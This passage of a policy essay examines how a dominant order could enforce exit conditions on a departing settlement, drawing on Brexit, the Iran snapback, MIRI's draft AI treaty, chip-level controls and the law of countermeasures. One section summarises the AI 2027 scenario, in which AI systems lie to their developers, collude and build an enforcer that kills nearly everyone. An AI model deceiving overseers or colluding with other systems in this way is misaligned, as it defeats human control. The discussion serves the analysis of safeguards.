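Some members will be more honest than that. Suppose 500 of 1,000 accused groups are guilty, and a side in the wrong admits it 20% of the time.

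| Default rule | Guilty groups that face a remedy | Guilty groups that escape | Innocent groups that face a remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadlock means no remedy | 100 | 400 | 0 |
| Deadlock means a remedy | 500 | 0 | 400 |

The default also affects what the two sides agree to before they vote. If deadlock means a remedy, even an innocent settlement would accept any deal less harmful to it than the remedy, such as permanent inspectors in a few of its buildings. Even a guilty settlement has no reason to offer anything if deadlock means no remedy.

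Under a third possible default, deadlock sends the case to an outside judge. If the judge would find against 90% of guilty groups and 10% of innocent ones, a guilty group should be willing to give up about 90 units to avoid a ruling, and an innocent one only about 10. Of the three defaults, only this one makes the amount a group would concede depend on its guilt.

Changing the number of seats doesn't avoid the problem. If seats followed population, a settlement of 100,000 facing an order of a billion would have about one vote in 10,000 and would lose every time. An independent chair with a casting vote would turn the joint body into a small tribunal, and the two sides would again have to find someone independent.

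The joint body also needs rules for missing evidence and missed deadlines. Like a tribunal, it could disregard any record that one side withholds. A deadline is useful only if missing it has a consequence. The seal on a data centre could end after ten days unless the body votes to extend it. If the seal lasted until the body voted to remove it, the order's members could keep it in place by not turning up.

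### Leaving the European Union

The United Kingdom left the European Union in January 2020 under a Withdrawal Agreement that still binds it. Its duties include protecting the rights of EU citizens who already lived there, paying its share of earlier EU commitments, and following special trade rules for Northern Ireland. Brexit is one of the closest real examples of a departure with exit conditions, although the EU has continuing duties too.

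A Joint Committee of the two sides oversees the agreement and can decide only by mutual consent. If one side accuses the other of a breach, the procedure for most disputes is as follows:

1. The accuser notifies the other side, and they try to settle the matter in the Joint Committee.
2. If they haven't settled it after three months, either side may ask for an arbitration panel. Each side chooses two of the five arbitrators, and those four choose the chair. If they can't agree, the head of the Permanent Court of Arbitration, an organisation in The Hague that administers arbitrations, draws a name by lot from candidates whom both sides proposed in advance.
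3. The panel has 12 months to make a binding ruling, or six months if the case is urgent.
4. If the loser does not comply within a reasonable time, the panel may order it to pay the winner a lump sum or a continuing penalty.
5. If the loser doesn't pay within a month, or still hasn't complied six months after the panel confirmed its failure, the winner may suspend some of its own obligations. The suspension must be temporary and proportionate to the breach. If the loser challenges its extent within ten days, the suspension can't start until the panel has ruled.

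If the Joint Committee deadlocks, the case therefore goes to outsiders. Drawing lots keeps either side from blocking a ruling by rejecting every candidate for chair.

The procedure would be slow for a case about suffering. Someone determined to resist could delay suspension for about two years, not counting the "reasonable time" for compliance. The panel must also refer questions about the meaning of EU law to the EU's own court, whose answer binds it. Under an equivalent rule, the settlement's joint body would have to ask the order's court what "suffer" means.

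Suspension would also work differently between such unequal parties than between the UK and the EU, which each have obligations that the other values. If the settlement suspended its main obligation in protest, which would probably be to admit inspectors, it would look guilty. The order's main obligation would be to leave the settlement alone, so allowing the order to suspend it would make forced reabsorption the last step of the procedure. Neither side may suspend the part of the Withdrawal Agreement that protects citizens' rights, and an exit agreement could prevent forced reabsorption by protecting the settlement's self-government in the same way.

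### The sandeel case

The UK and the EU have used a similar procedure under a separate treaty, the Trade and Cooperation Agreement, which covers their later relationship. In March 2024 the UK banned fishing for sandeels, small fish that puffins and other seabirds eat, in the English waters of the North Sea and in all Scottish waters. The ban applied to every country's boats, but Danish boats had taken most of the catch. The treaty gave EU boats access to UK waters until June 2026. After consultations failed, the EU asked for a tribunal in October 2024.

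In April 2025, the three arbitrators accepted that the UK had based the ban on the best available science and had not discriminated against EU boats. The treaty also required the UK to have regard to whether its measures were proportionate. The arbitrators found that it had met this duty for Scottish waters but not for English ones, because the decision-makers for those waters hadn't properly weighed the benefits of the ban against the loss of the EU's temporary right of access. They did not order the UK to reopen the English waters. The British government said it would correct the fault but didn't have to lift the ban.

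The EU therefore won on one important point, but the boats stayed out. This was probably a reasonable result, since a decision can be right even if the people making it overlooked something. But under the settlement, if the order seized all ten data centres without considering a milder measure, a similar ruling might only require it to reconsider, and let it keep them in the meantime. The exit agreement should therefore state whether a remedy ends when a tribunal finds that the order decided on it improperly.

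The case was much quicker than most disputes between states. According to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Annual Report 2025* (2025), the final report was due within 130 days of the tribunal's formation. The states in another dispute asked for an award within 60 days, though even that could be a long time for a suffering mind.

### The Iran snapback

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had the opposite default. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. The other participants were China, France, Germany, Russia, the UK, the United States and the EU. Western governments worried that if Iran cheated, Russia or China would veto new sanctions in the UN Security Council. The negotiators therefore arranged for the old sanctions to return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted.

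A participant with a complaint was first supposed to take it to a Joint Commission, where each participant had a seat, and then possibly to foreign ministers and an advisory board. These steps were meant to take about five weeks. If the complaint remained unresolved, the participant could notify the Security Council of what it believed to be "significant non-performance". If the Council didn't pass a resolution within 30 days to continue the relief, the earlier UN sanctions came back automatically, which became known as snapback.

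Any permanent member of the Council could veto such a resolution. So a single accuser with a veto, such as France, could restore the sanctions even if the other 14 members thought Iran was innocent. The process never required anyone to find that Iran had committed a violation.

The deal used a different voting rule for inspections. If Iran and the inspectors couldn't agree on access to a suspicious site within 14 days, five of the Joint Commission's eight members could decide what Iran had to do. Iran, Russia and China together couldn't block access, because the four Western states and the EU had five votes. When the United States left the deal in 2018, the remaining Western members had only four votes. A voting rule that depends on a particular majority may stop working when one member leaves.

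The American departure also caused a dispute about who could use snapback. In August 2020 the United States tried to trigger snapback, arguing that the Council's resolution still listed it as a participant. Thirteen of the Council's 15 members disagreed. The United States announced that the sanctions were back, but almost every other government ignored this.

France, Germany and the UK triggered snapback on 28 August 2025, when Iran's stock of enriched uranium was far above the deal's limit. On 19 September a resolution to continue sanctions relief failed in the Council, with four votes for, nine against and two abstentions. A week later, a proposal from Russia and China to allow six more months failed by the same margin. The UN sanctions returned that weekend.

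Iran, Russia and China rejected the result. They argued that the three European states had not properly completed the dispute procedure and had lost the right to use the deal's remedies by breaking their own promises of sanctions relief. The Europeans replied that they had begun the procedure in January 2020 and that Iran had exceeded the limits for years. In October 2025, Iran, Russia and China declared that the underlying Council resolution had expired on schedule, while Western governments treated the restored sanctions as binding. The deal provided no judge to decide whether the Europeans had validly triggered the sanctions' return.

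Snapback solved the veto problem, because Iran's friends could not protect it by blocking a vote. The Europeans also had good evidence that Iran had exceeded the limits, though Iran blamed the earlier American withdrawal. But the same procedure would have worked just as well for an invented violation. It also restored the old sanctions as a package, regardless of how serious the breach was.

Under a snapback clause in an exit agreement, a single accusation could return the settlement to the order's rule unless the order voted to spare it. The analogy is imperfect because Iran had warned that it would treat renewed sanctions as a reason to stop keeping its side of the deal. Its accusers therefore had something to lose, whereas the settlement may have no comparable threat to make. If an order wants automatic remedies at all, it should limit them to mild and reversible ones, such as readmitting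 inspectors, and let a named judge decide whether the accuser has followed the procedure.

### A draft agreement on superintelligence

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes a joint body for a much more dangerous subject. MIRI is a nonprofit that warns that superintelligence could kill everyone. An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would govern a coalition of states that ban the largest AI training runs. The website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has a different version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. The two versions use nearly the same wording on accusations but give the power to decide to very different councils.

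| | The paper | The web version |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Council | The United States and China at first, with room for others | The five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states |
| Most Council decisions | Consensus, without which nothing changes | Majority vote |
| Inspecting a suspicious site at short notice | Consensus | Majority vote |
| Medium-sized training runs | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve | Approved if the treaty's agency doesn't reply within 30 days, though it can extend the time |
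| Amending the agreement | Consensus of the Council | No state votes against, or none rejects a Council recommendation within 90 days |

Under Article XI, any party may raise a concern about another party's compliance, including a concern that it has misused force under the agreement. The accused party has 36 hours to acknowledge the notice and five days to explain itself. This procedure is based on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows up to ten days for a reply. If the explanation doesn't resolve the matter, the accuser may ask the Executive Council for help. The Council must share any relevant information it holds, and it may ask its technical staff for documents, hold closed sessions or order an inspection.

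If the Council determines that there was a violation, its possible responses include:

- requiring more monitoring or further restrictions on AI activities
- requiring the violator to give up AI hardware
- calling for sanctions
- recommending that states take "Protective Actions", which can include military force.

The five-day limit applies only to the accused. Article XI sets no deadline for the Council's finding and no default outcome if the Council delays. Neither version requires an accused Council member to step aside. In the paper, this seems to let China and the United States each block a finding against itself. Either could also block an inspection of its own territory, although both would still have their own intelligence services and permanent inspectors at declared sites. A state without a seat would have no such protection if the two members agreed that it was guilty.

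Under the web version, eight of the 15 members could find against any state if all of them voted. This removes the veto, but a large bloc could then condemn an innocent rival. The paper instead treats consensus as a safeguard against temporary pressure to weaken the agreement. It works well for that because a deadlock leaves the ban in place, but it also lets a guilty member block a finding against itself.

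The missing finding matters less because Article XII lets a single state act without one. If there is "credible evidence" that someone is trying to build superintelligence in breach of the agreement, or is about to, any party may take necessary and proportionate Protective Actions. These can include cyberattacks, seizing chips and bombing AI hardware. They should be a last resort, and except in emergencies a state should first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council.

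Under a definition elsewhere in the draft, the parties must assume that any unauthorised project that exceeds the training limits aims to create superintelligence. This makes the evidence easier to find, because an accuser has to show only how much computing the project used, not what its owners intended. An equivalent rule for the settlement would treat any unapproved large program as a suffering mind, even though many such programs would probably be harmless.

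The rest of Article XII is meant to prevent abuse. States may not use Protective Actions as a pretext for taking territory, changing a regime, extracting resources or pursuing wider military aims, and the article bans permanent occupation and annexation. The acting state must publicly explain its purpose, identify its targets, state the conditions for stopping and promise to stop once they are met. It may delay this statement until security permits. It must limit harm to civilians "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements".

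The action must end when the coalition certifies that the dangerous activity has stopped, the accused verifiably surrenders or destroys the relevant hardware, or the acting state decides that the threat is over. Other parties promise not to retaliate against an action that meets the requirements. The Executive Council reviews every action afterwards and can respond to an improper one with the measures in Article XI. In the web version, the Council also reports to a conference of all the parties.

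The ban on annexation would be valuable in an exit agreement because it would let the order destroy or seize a dangerous machine without giving it a right to govern the machine's owners. However, the article bans only permanent occupation and sets no limit on a temporary one. The later review is also weak if the two-member Council needs consensus to condemn an attack. Suppose the United States bombs a data centre in another country and China argues that the attack was unnecessary. The United States could veto its own condemnation. Because deadlock prevents the Council from finding a violation before the bombing or an abuse after it, the consensus rule favours whoever acts first.

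The drafters hope that fast procedures will persuade states to wait for a ruling, but they concede that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires. That is probably true of the United States and China. But if an order can make its enforcer wait for permission, postponing the review until after the enforcer has acted is harder to justify.

The agreement has no end date, but Article XV lets a state withdraw if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. The state must give 12 months' notice and spend those months proving that it won't be able to build dangerous AI after it leaves. To do so, it must hand over or permanently disable its chip-making equipment and every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. A settlement that left on these terms would probably have to give up all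 ten data centres first.

Even then, other states could take Protective Actions against it. The drafters cite the UN sanctions on North Korea in 2006, after it had announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But only a party can raise a concern under Article XI, so a state that has left could not start a complaint if others misused force against it. The Council would still have to review the action, and a friendly party could complain on the state's behalf. An exit agreement should give the departed group its own right to complain, since it may most need protection from false accusations after it has lost its seat.

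### Rules enforced by chips

The MIRI paper mentions some ways to make withdrawal physically harder. The United States and China could install switches in each other's chip clusters that would let either country permanently shut down the other's. New chips could also need regular approval from several countries to keep working. Unlike the web version, the paper also lists remote switch-off by the Executive Council as a possible way of monitoring chips. With mechanisms like these, a joint body's decision could take effect without anyone sending troops.

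*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes how such chips might work. Each AI chip would have a second processor inside a tamper-proof enclosure. This processor would check each computation against a set of rules and block any that the rules prohibited. It would accept new rules only if all the designated approvers, probably major states or groups of states, had cryptographically signed them.

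The rules would expire after a period such as three months, so that nobody could keep using an old version. If the approvers haven't agreed on new rules by then, the chips need a default rule. Aarne and Petrie consider several, which would have different effects if the order and the settlement were the two approvers:

| When the rules expire without agreement | Likely effect in the settlement's case |
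|---|---|
| The chips lock | The order can shut down the data centres by refusing to sign |
| One approver can extend the old rules | The settlement can keep lenient rules indefinitely |
| A majority can extend the old rules | With two approvers, a majority means both, so either can still make the chips lock |
| The chips fall back to a permanent set of basic rules | Small computations and approved programs continue, while larger projects stop |

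Locking is especially dangerous if one side has secretly found a way around the restrictions, because it could refuse to sign and disable everyone's chips except its own. Letting one approver extend the rules is risky in a subtler way, because after both sides sign a stricter version, one could secretly extend the old version for some of its own chips. Those chips couldn't detect the newer version. The processors could report which rules they were using, but a cheating side could claim that the chips had been lost in transit.

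The fallback to basic rules looks best for the settlement, because its hospital could keep running approved software during a dispute while the order could still stop a large new simulation. Aarne and Petrie compare these basic rules to a bill of rights, but they warn that early versions of the technology probably could not support them. The approvers would also have to agree beforehand on which programs to approve, and the protection would keep an approved program running even if it turned out to suffer.

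More approvers would give the designers more choice. If new rules need seven of ten signatures, for example, any group with four can block a change. A single settlement will never have four signatures, but all the departed groups might share them. Aarne and Petrie similarly suggest that small states could act together as one approver. A shared vote would protect the settlement only if the other groups cared about its case, but some of them might want its customers.

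Permits for individual chips create the same choice between defaults. If a chip needs permits from both the order and the settlement, either can switch it off by withholding its permit. If a permit from either is enough, the settlement can keep the chip running even if the order objects. Building the rule into hardware makes it harder to break without making it fairer.

Chips are also limited in what they can detect. Aarne and Petrie note that whether a computation is malicious often depends on what people do with the results, which a chip can't observe. Suffering would be at least as hard to recognise. A chip could check whether a program was on an approved list or how much computing it used, but someone would have to decide which programs belonged on the list.

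Would both sides keep to such an arrangement? Aarne and Petrie use a simple model of two rival powers. In a version of it with convenient numbers, keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each side, winning an AI race is worth 1.5, and losing the race or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. Suppose the side that breaks the agreement first has a 75% chance of winning if there is no catastrophe. If p is the probability of catastrophe, breaking the agreement is worth

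(1 − p) × 0.75 × 1.5

This is less than 1 if p is above about 11%. Aarne and Petrie similarly conclude that a perceived risk of around 10% could be enough to keep both sides in.

But if the order had a 99% chance of winning a conflict with the settlement, it would stay in the agreement only if the risk of catastrophe were above 33%. A fight with a settlement of 100,000 people is unlikely to be that dangerous. So the result offers some hope for agreements between great powers but very little for the settlement.

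Aarne and Petrie think that chips which only verify compliance would probably be more stable between rival powers than chips which enforce rules. With verification alone, if one side cheats, the other can respond at once, whereas enforced rules might keep restraining the honest side after the cheat has escaped them. But the settlement has little to respond with, so it has more reason to want chips that physically restrain the order's enforcer as well as the settlement's own data centres.

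Each side would also have to trust the equipment. Aarne and Petrie suggest that rival blocs could each build one of two processors in every chip, and the chip would lock if the processors' outputs differed. This would make a hidden back door less useful, but either side might be able to stop the chip by making its own processor give a different output. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* criticises a different plan, for monitoring about 99% of the world's AI computing. He points out that the parties would still have to trust the monitoring hardware, the inspectors, the standards of evidence and the bodies that settle disputes, and trust each other not to use inspections for spying.

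### An AI built by both sides

The two sides could go further and build a single AI to enforce their agreement. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could go wrong. In one of its two endings, the United States and China make peace in 2029 with the help of their most advanced AI systems. The two systems jointly design a successor, Consensus-1, whose main task is to enforce the treaty, and new chips that will run only Consensus-1. Both countries gradually replace their old chips and hand over their military power.

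The two AI systems have made a deal with each other, and Consensus-1 has inherited the goals of both, but the humans think it is a neutral enforcer. Consensus-1 kills nearly everyone the following year.

In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the American system reached the negotiating table after lying about research into how AI systems work internally, probably because the finished research could have exposed its real goals. It also understood that it had to make the next generation of AI loyal to itself rather than to humans. A jointly built enforcer gives such a system an excellent opportunity to do this, since the humans on both sides are asking it to design its own replacement.

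This is a serious objection because joint control normally relies on the two sides wanting different things. If the order proposes a definition of suffering that favours its enforcer, the settlement's experts have a strong reason to find the problem and refuse to sign. But a veto doesn't help against a flaw that neither side can see. If the settlement's AI adviser and the order's enforcer both want something that the humans don't, they could each recommend the same design, and their agreement would make the design look safer than it was.

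The story shows that the two sides would need to check whether the systems advising them could be cooperating against both, but it is not evidence that such cooperation will happen. The AI Futures Project describes *AI 2027* as an attempt at accurate prediction and says it is "not a recommendation or exhortation".

Consensus-1 appears again in the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a scenario with more competing AI companies. According to one reader's comment on the scenario, the system limits one AI to 25% of the resources in space and another to 50%, and robotic police enforce ownership. Those limits can be measured, which makes them easier to enforce impartially than a ban on suffering. Another reader objects that the scenario treats Consensus-1 as an impartial arbiter and wrongly assumes that humans would stay in charge of it.

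The settlement and the order would be less evenly matched than the United States and China are in these stories. The settlement might have no advanced AI of its own and have to borrow the order's tools to inspect the new judge. A single deceptive system could then fool both sides without a secret deal. The settlement could ask to use older, simpler models for the inspection, which might be less able to deceive anyone but might also miss more.

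The two sides could also give the joint AI much less power than Consensus-1 has. It could decide whether a data centre should stay sealed while people or separate systems controlled the locks, so that a bad judge couldn't seize everything at once. The two sides could also keep the ability to switch it off. But if either side can switch it off alone, the one that expects to lose will do so just before the ruling. If both have to agree, a judge that has deceived only one of them will stay on. Either way, the exit agreement has to specify whether the data centre is sealed or open while the judge is off.

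## Targeted remedies and the test of proportionality

A seal on a data centre only keeps things as they are while the case is open. If the adjudicator finds that the settlement's public research institute did run minds that suffered there, it needs a remedy stronger than a warning but less severe than forced reabsorption. A targeted remedy applies only to the violation, the equipment used or the people responsible, and lets the settlement keep governing itself.

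### Six remedies

| Remedy | Whom it harms | What it stops | Can the order undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice and time to cure | Any minds that suffer during the wait | Breaches that the settlement is willing to end | Yes |
| Added monitoring | Everyone whose records the inspectors read | Repetition where the inspectors are looking | Mostly, though inspectors can't forget secrets |
| Removing the equipment | Everyone who relied on it | The violation at that site | Yes, if someone stores the equipment |
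| Rescue or asylum for victims | The institute, and perhaps a mind that didn't want to move | The suffering of those particular minds | Rarely, once the minds have a new home |
| Sanctions on those responsible | The offenders and their families | Further offences by the same people | Fines yes, years in prison no |
| Suspending trade or services | Potentially all 100,000 residents | Nothing directly | Trade can resume, but bankrupt firms may not reopen |

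The order of the table is only rough, since prison is worse for an engineer than a month without imports.

A notice would name the program and give the institute a few days to stop it. This suits an honest mistake, such as a brain model whose makers thought it couldn't feel anything. But a notice also gives a dishonest institute time to wipe its machines, so the enforcer should copy the records first. The institute should have to pause and save the program rather than delete it.

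Monitoring prevents the institute from restarting the program in the same building. It may also lead the institute to move the work to another building, so inspectors need to track the chips and electricity as well as the staff.

Removing equipment has a precedent in Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade. Under an 1835 treaty with Spain, naval officers could seize a Spanish ship equipped for slaving, even if it had no captives on board. Shackles counted as evidence, as did far more water casks than a crew would need. A joint British and Spanish court judged each case. The treaty required the authorities to break up condemned ships because slavers had been buying them back at auction. Computer chips are harder to judge than shackles because the same chips can run a hospital. Storing the removed chips with a third community would let the settlement recover them if the finding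 was wrong.

The British navy also freed about 150,000 people from slave ships. It landed many of them in Sierra Leone, where officials bound some to apprenticeships and recruited others into the army, often with little regard for what they wanted. An order that rescues minds could make the same mistake. It could pause the minds and store their state, which would stop the suffering at once, and then restart them somewhere better. But copying a mind to the order's computers rescues nobody if the original keeps running. If the suffering comes from the program itself, moving it won't help, and altering it might produce a different mind. A mind that can speak could ask for asylum, but inspectors shouldn't rely on this, because its makers may have trained it never to ask.

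Sanctions on the people responsible spare most residents. The settlement's own courts could try the institute's director first, with an outside court stepping in only if they refused or held a sham trial. The settlement would keep control of its criminal law as long as it was willing to enforce it. The International Criminal Court divides work with national courts on a similar principle.

Suspending trade puts pressure on everyone in the hope that they will put pressure on the institute. *Countermeasures*, the International Law Commission's commentary on how states may respond to a wrong, quotes a UN committee that distinguished pressure on a governing elite from "collateral infliction of suffering upon the most vulnerable groups". The two main UN human rights covenants forbid depriving a people of its means of subsistence. By analogy, the order might stop selling chips to the settlement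 but not food or medicine.

### The three steps of the test

Proportionality is the requirement that a remedy be suited to its aim, no harsher than needed, and not excessive for the wrong. Courts in many countries apply these as three successive steps. If the aim is to stop the institute from running suffering minds, they work as follows:

1. Suitability: the remedy must help to achieve the aim. A ban on the settlement's fruit exports probably fails, because the institute doesn't sell fruit.
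2. Necessity: no milder remedy may work as well. Seizing all ten data centres fails if removing the chips from one and inspecting the other nine would be just as effective.
3. Balance: the harm that the remedy does must not outweigh the good. If one mind felt slight discomfort for a minute, and the only sure way to prevent a repetition is to close the computers that run the hospital, the order should accept some risk.

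Germany's constitutional court used this kind of reasoning in 1958, after Bavaria refused to license a new pharmacy, saying the area already had enough. Bavaria argued that too much competition would make pharmacists careless and endanger public health. The court accepted the aim but struck down the restriction, because the state could protect patients by regulating how pharmacists sold medicines.

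The necessity step rules out fewer harsh remedies than it seems to, because a harsher remedy usually works at least slightly better than a milder one. If inspectors would stop 99% of the suffering and forced reabsorption would stop 99.9%, reabsorption passes the necessity step. The outcome then depends on the third step, where the adjudicator has to weigh the extra 0.9% of suffering prevented against the self-government of 100,000 people.

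Critics doubt that anyone can do this objectively. The American judge Antonin Scalia compared a similar balancing exercise to judging whether a particular line is longer than a particular rock is heavy. The objection is fair, but an adjudicator without such a test would still have to choose a remedy. The test at least requires the adjudicator to state its aim and explain why it rejected milder options, so the settlement's lawyers can challenge specific reasons.

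### Complying, compensating and punishing

Whether a remedy is excessive depends on its purpose. Suppose the violation was worth 10 units to the institute and caused 40 units of suffering, and the institute stopped as soon as it received notice.

If the aim is only to restore compliance, the order may need to do little more than check that the program has stayed off. If the aim is compensation, the institute would owe 40 units to the minds, not to the order. Compensating them would be difficult. The institute could perhaps fund a pleasant existence for the survivors, but if it has deleted the minds, there may be nobody left to compensate. Punishment depends on blame as well as harm, so a director who knew that the program suffered would deserve a much harsher sentence than one who had good reason to think it couldn't.

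An adjudicator that doesn't choose between restoring compliance and punishing a violation could justify almost any remedy. For example, it could seize a data centre to restore compliance, then keep it as punishment after the institute had complied.

### How states may respond to a breach

International law mostly chooses the first aim, with reparation as well. A countermeasure is an act that would normally break a state's obligations but is lawful as a response to another state's breach. The International Law Commission set out the rules in Articles 49 to 54 of its 2001 articles on state responsibility:

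- Article 49 allows countermeasures only against the responsible state and only to make it comply. They should be reversible as far as possible.
- Article 50 rules out force and any breach of fundamental human rights.
- Article 51 requires them to be commensurate with the injury, taking into account the gravity of the wrong and the rights in question.
- Article 52 requires a demand for compliance, notice and an offer to negotiate, though a state may take urgent steps first to preserve its rights. Once the wrong has stopped and a court with binding authority has the case, countermeasures must normally stop too.
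- Article 53 ends them when the responsible state has met its obligations.
- Article 54 leaves open what states may do about a breach that hasn't injured them.

A state that takes countermeasures acts at its own risk. If it was mistaken about the breach, it may have committed a wrong itself, even if it honestly believed the accusation. An exit agreement could copy this rule by making the order liable for any remedy based on a false charge.

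Article 52 allows urgent steps, such as freezing assets before the accused state can move them. The same reasoning would apply to sealing the data centre before giving notice.

Article 54 matters in the settlement's case because the victims are the minds, not the order, and they have no state to act for them. The International Law Commission found that practice on such cases was "limited and rather embryonic". In 1998, for example, Britain banned Yugoslav airlines because of the crisis in Kosovo, without giving the year's notice that its aviation treaty required. Britain said that President Milošević's government had lost the right to insist on notice because of his human rights record. Yugoslavia called the ban unlawful. The order would avoid this argument if the exit agreement expressly let it act on behalf of the minds.

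The leading case on what counts as proportionate arose from a dispute over changing planes. In 1978 Pan American wanted to fly passengers from the US west coast to Paris, moving them to a smaller plane in London. France thought its aviation agreement with the United States didn't allow the switch, and on 3 May it refused to let the passengers off in Paris. The United States proposed arbitration the next day. It also started a procedure that led to an order on 31 May banning French flights from Paris to the west coast via Montreal. The ban never took effect, because the two governments signed an arbitration agreement in July.

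In the *Air Services Agreement Case* (1978), the arbitrators found that Pan American was entitled to change planes and that the United States was entitled to impose a ban in response. They said that a countermeasure needs "some degree of equivalence" with the breach, though judges can only estimate this equivalence. They looked beyond the two sides' financial losses because the United States had aviation agreements with many other countries, so a principle was at stake as well as one airline's income. They found that the ban was not "clearly disproportionate", though one of the three arbitrators, Paul Reuter, had serious doubts.

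Counting principles as well as losses is reasonable, but it would strongly favor the order. An order with 1,000 exit agreements could call every small breach a threat to the whole system. The ban on suffering is also so important that almost any response to a breach of it could look proportionate. The exit agreement should therefore set a maximum remedy for each kind of breach.

The Arbitral Tribunal warned that countermeasures can provoke retaliation, and said they should be a "wager on the wisdom, not on the weakness of the other Party". It also held that the right to start countermeasures disappears to the extent that a tribunal can act and order interim measures. France and the United States had to create their tribunal after their dispute began. If the exit agreement sets one up before the settlement leaves, the enforcer would, by this reasoning, have little excuse for acting alone.

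A dispute over the Danube gives an example of a disproportionate response. Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed in 1977 to build a system of dams together, but Hungary later abandoned the work. Czechoslovakia responded by diverting most of the river into a canal on its own territory. According to the United Nations commentary *Article 51. Proportionality*, the International Court of Justice accepted that Hungary had broken the treaty but found the diversion disproportionate, because Czechoslovakia had taken sole control of a shared resource. The order would make a similar mistake if it took all ten data centres because of what happened in one.

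Countermeasures can also harm people who have their own rights. Mexico tried to justify a tax that hurt American-owned sweetener companies as a response to American breaches of their free trade agreement. One tribunal held in 2007 that Mexico could have pursued its aim through measures that didn't impair the investors' protections. Another held in 2008 that the rights belonged to the investors, not the United States, so an American breach couldn't cancel them. An exit agreement could likewise give the settlement's residents rights that they would keep regardless of any violation by their government.

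The law of countermeasures is a poor model in one respect. It exists because states usually have no common authority to enforce their rights, whereas the order has an enforcer that can overpower the settlement. During the drafting, many Commission members from developing countries feared that powerful states would use countermeasures to pressure weak ones, which couldn't realistically respond in kind. The settlement would be in the same position as those weak states from the day it left.

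### How large a sanction has to be

If the order wants to deter violations as well as stop them, it can calculate a minimum. Suppose that a violation gains the settlement g, that the adjudicator finds it with probability q, and that a finding costs the settlement S. The expected loss is q × S. Violating the condition doesn't pay if this is at least as large as the gain:

S ≥ g / q

If g is 10 and q is 0.5, S must be at least 20. S includes any gain the order confiscates, so taking back the 10 units and adding a fine of 10 would be enough. A smaller sanction would leave the violation profitable on average, and a larger one needs some other justification.

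False findings raise the minimum. If a settlement that complies still faces a false finding with probability r, complying has an expected cost of r × S. A violation then increases the risk of punishment only by q − r, and the condition becomes

S ≥ g / (q − r)

| Chance of finding a violator (q) | Chance of a false finding (r) | Minimum sanction when g = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 20 |
| 50% | 10% | 25 |
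| 50% | 40% | 100 |
| 80% | 10% | 14 |

If violators and innocent groups are equally likely to be punished, no sanction deters anyone. With better detection, as in the last row, the order can use a milder sanction and apply it to fewer innocent groups. If the chance of detection were only 1%, the sanction would have to be at least 1,000, even with no false findings. That would be grossly excessive for a violation that caused 40 units of suffering. In that case, the order should spend money on inspections instead of raising the penalty.

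The formula treats the settlement as one person who calculates the odds. But the institute's director might keep the whole gain of 10 and bear only 1% of the settlement's loss of 20. Her expected loss would be 0.1, so a sanction that looked sufficient to deter the settlement would barely affect her. This is a strong argument for sanctioning the people responsible. No sanction will deter a director who believes that her program feels nothing, but a clear notice might stop her.

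Too large a sanction for a small breach can also remove the incentive to avoid a bigger one. The economist George Stigler pointed out in 1970 that a thief who will lose his hand for stealing five dollars might as well steal five thousand. He called the missing incentive marginal deterrence, the extra penalty that makes an offender prefer a smaller crime to a bigger one.

Suppose a settlement would gain 50 from running one suffering mind and 75 from running a million, with a 50% chance of detection either way. The sanction for running a million is 100.

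| Sanction for a single mind | Expected result of running one | Expected result of running a million | What the settlement does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 − 10 = 40 | 75 − 50 = 25 | Runs one |
| 100 | 50 − 50 = 0 | 75 − 50 = 25 | Runs a million |

The harsher rule would deter groups with less to gain, but it leads this group to create a million victims. A sanction of at least 100 for one mind and 150 for a million would deter it completely. But if forced reabsorption is the worst sanction the order can impose, and it already threatens that for the smaller violation, it can't threaten anything worse for the larger one.

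A settlement that expects reabsorption for running one mind also has nothing more to lose by deleting the mind and destroying the logs to cover this up. The penalty for the original breach should therefore be low enough that destroying victims or evidence can carry a much heavier one, and a group that reports its own violation should receive a lighter penalty.

### Starting small

In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied villages that had shared pastures, forests and irrigation systems for generations. Their penalties were usually graduated, starting low and rising with the seriousness of the offence and with repetition. In some Japanese villages, guards who caught someone taking from the commons out of season would demand a little money and sake. Ostrom thought a small penalty reminded the offender of the rule and reassured everyone else that somebody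 was watching. A heavy penalty could make a person who had broken a rule once in a bad year resent the whole arrangement.

The villagers knew one another and expected to share the commons for life, while the order and the settlement may have little contact. Laboratory experiments, which remove such ties, give less encouraging results about sanctions in general.

In 1992 Ostrom, Walker and Gardner gave groups of eight people a shared resource that paid poorly if everyone overused it. Without any means of cooperating, the groups earned 21% of the possible return. When members could pay to fine one another but couldn't talk, they earned 37%, but only 9% after subtracting the fines and the fees for imposing them. Groups that could talk once and chose their own system of fines earned 93%, or 90% after those costs. This suggests that the settlement should help write the list of sanctions before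 it leaves.

Sanctions were much less useful in later experiments that introduced mistakes. Grechenig, Nicklisch and Thöni (2010) let people punish one another for contributing too little to a common fund, but gave them unreliable information about who had contributed. People punished anyway, sometimes with no real evidence. When the information contained more than a little error, punishment failed to establish cooperation and left the groups poorer.

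Ambrus and Greiner (2012) varied how severe the punishment could be. When everyone could see exactly who had contributed, more severe punishment gave better results. When a contribution sometimes looked like a refusal, moderate punishment gave worse results than either no punishment or severe punishment. Moderate sanctions are therefore not necessarily the safest choice.

These experiments didn't test penalties that rise with each offence, and their participants lost only small sums. The best argument for graduated sanctions against departed groups may be that they limit the harm from false findings. An innocent group is much less likely to receive two false findings than one, so reserving harsher remedies for a second finding would rarely impose them on the innocent. This fails if the same harmless software causes both findings, just as repeating a screening test doesn't help if the same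 harmless condition triggers it each time.

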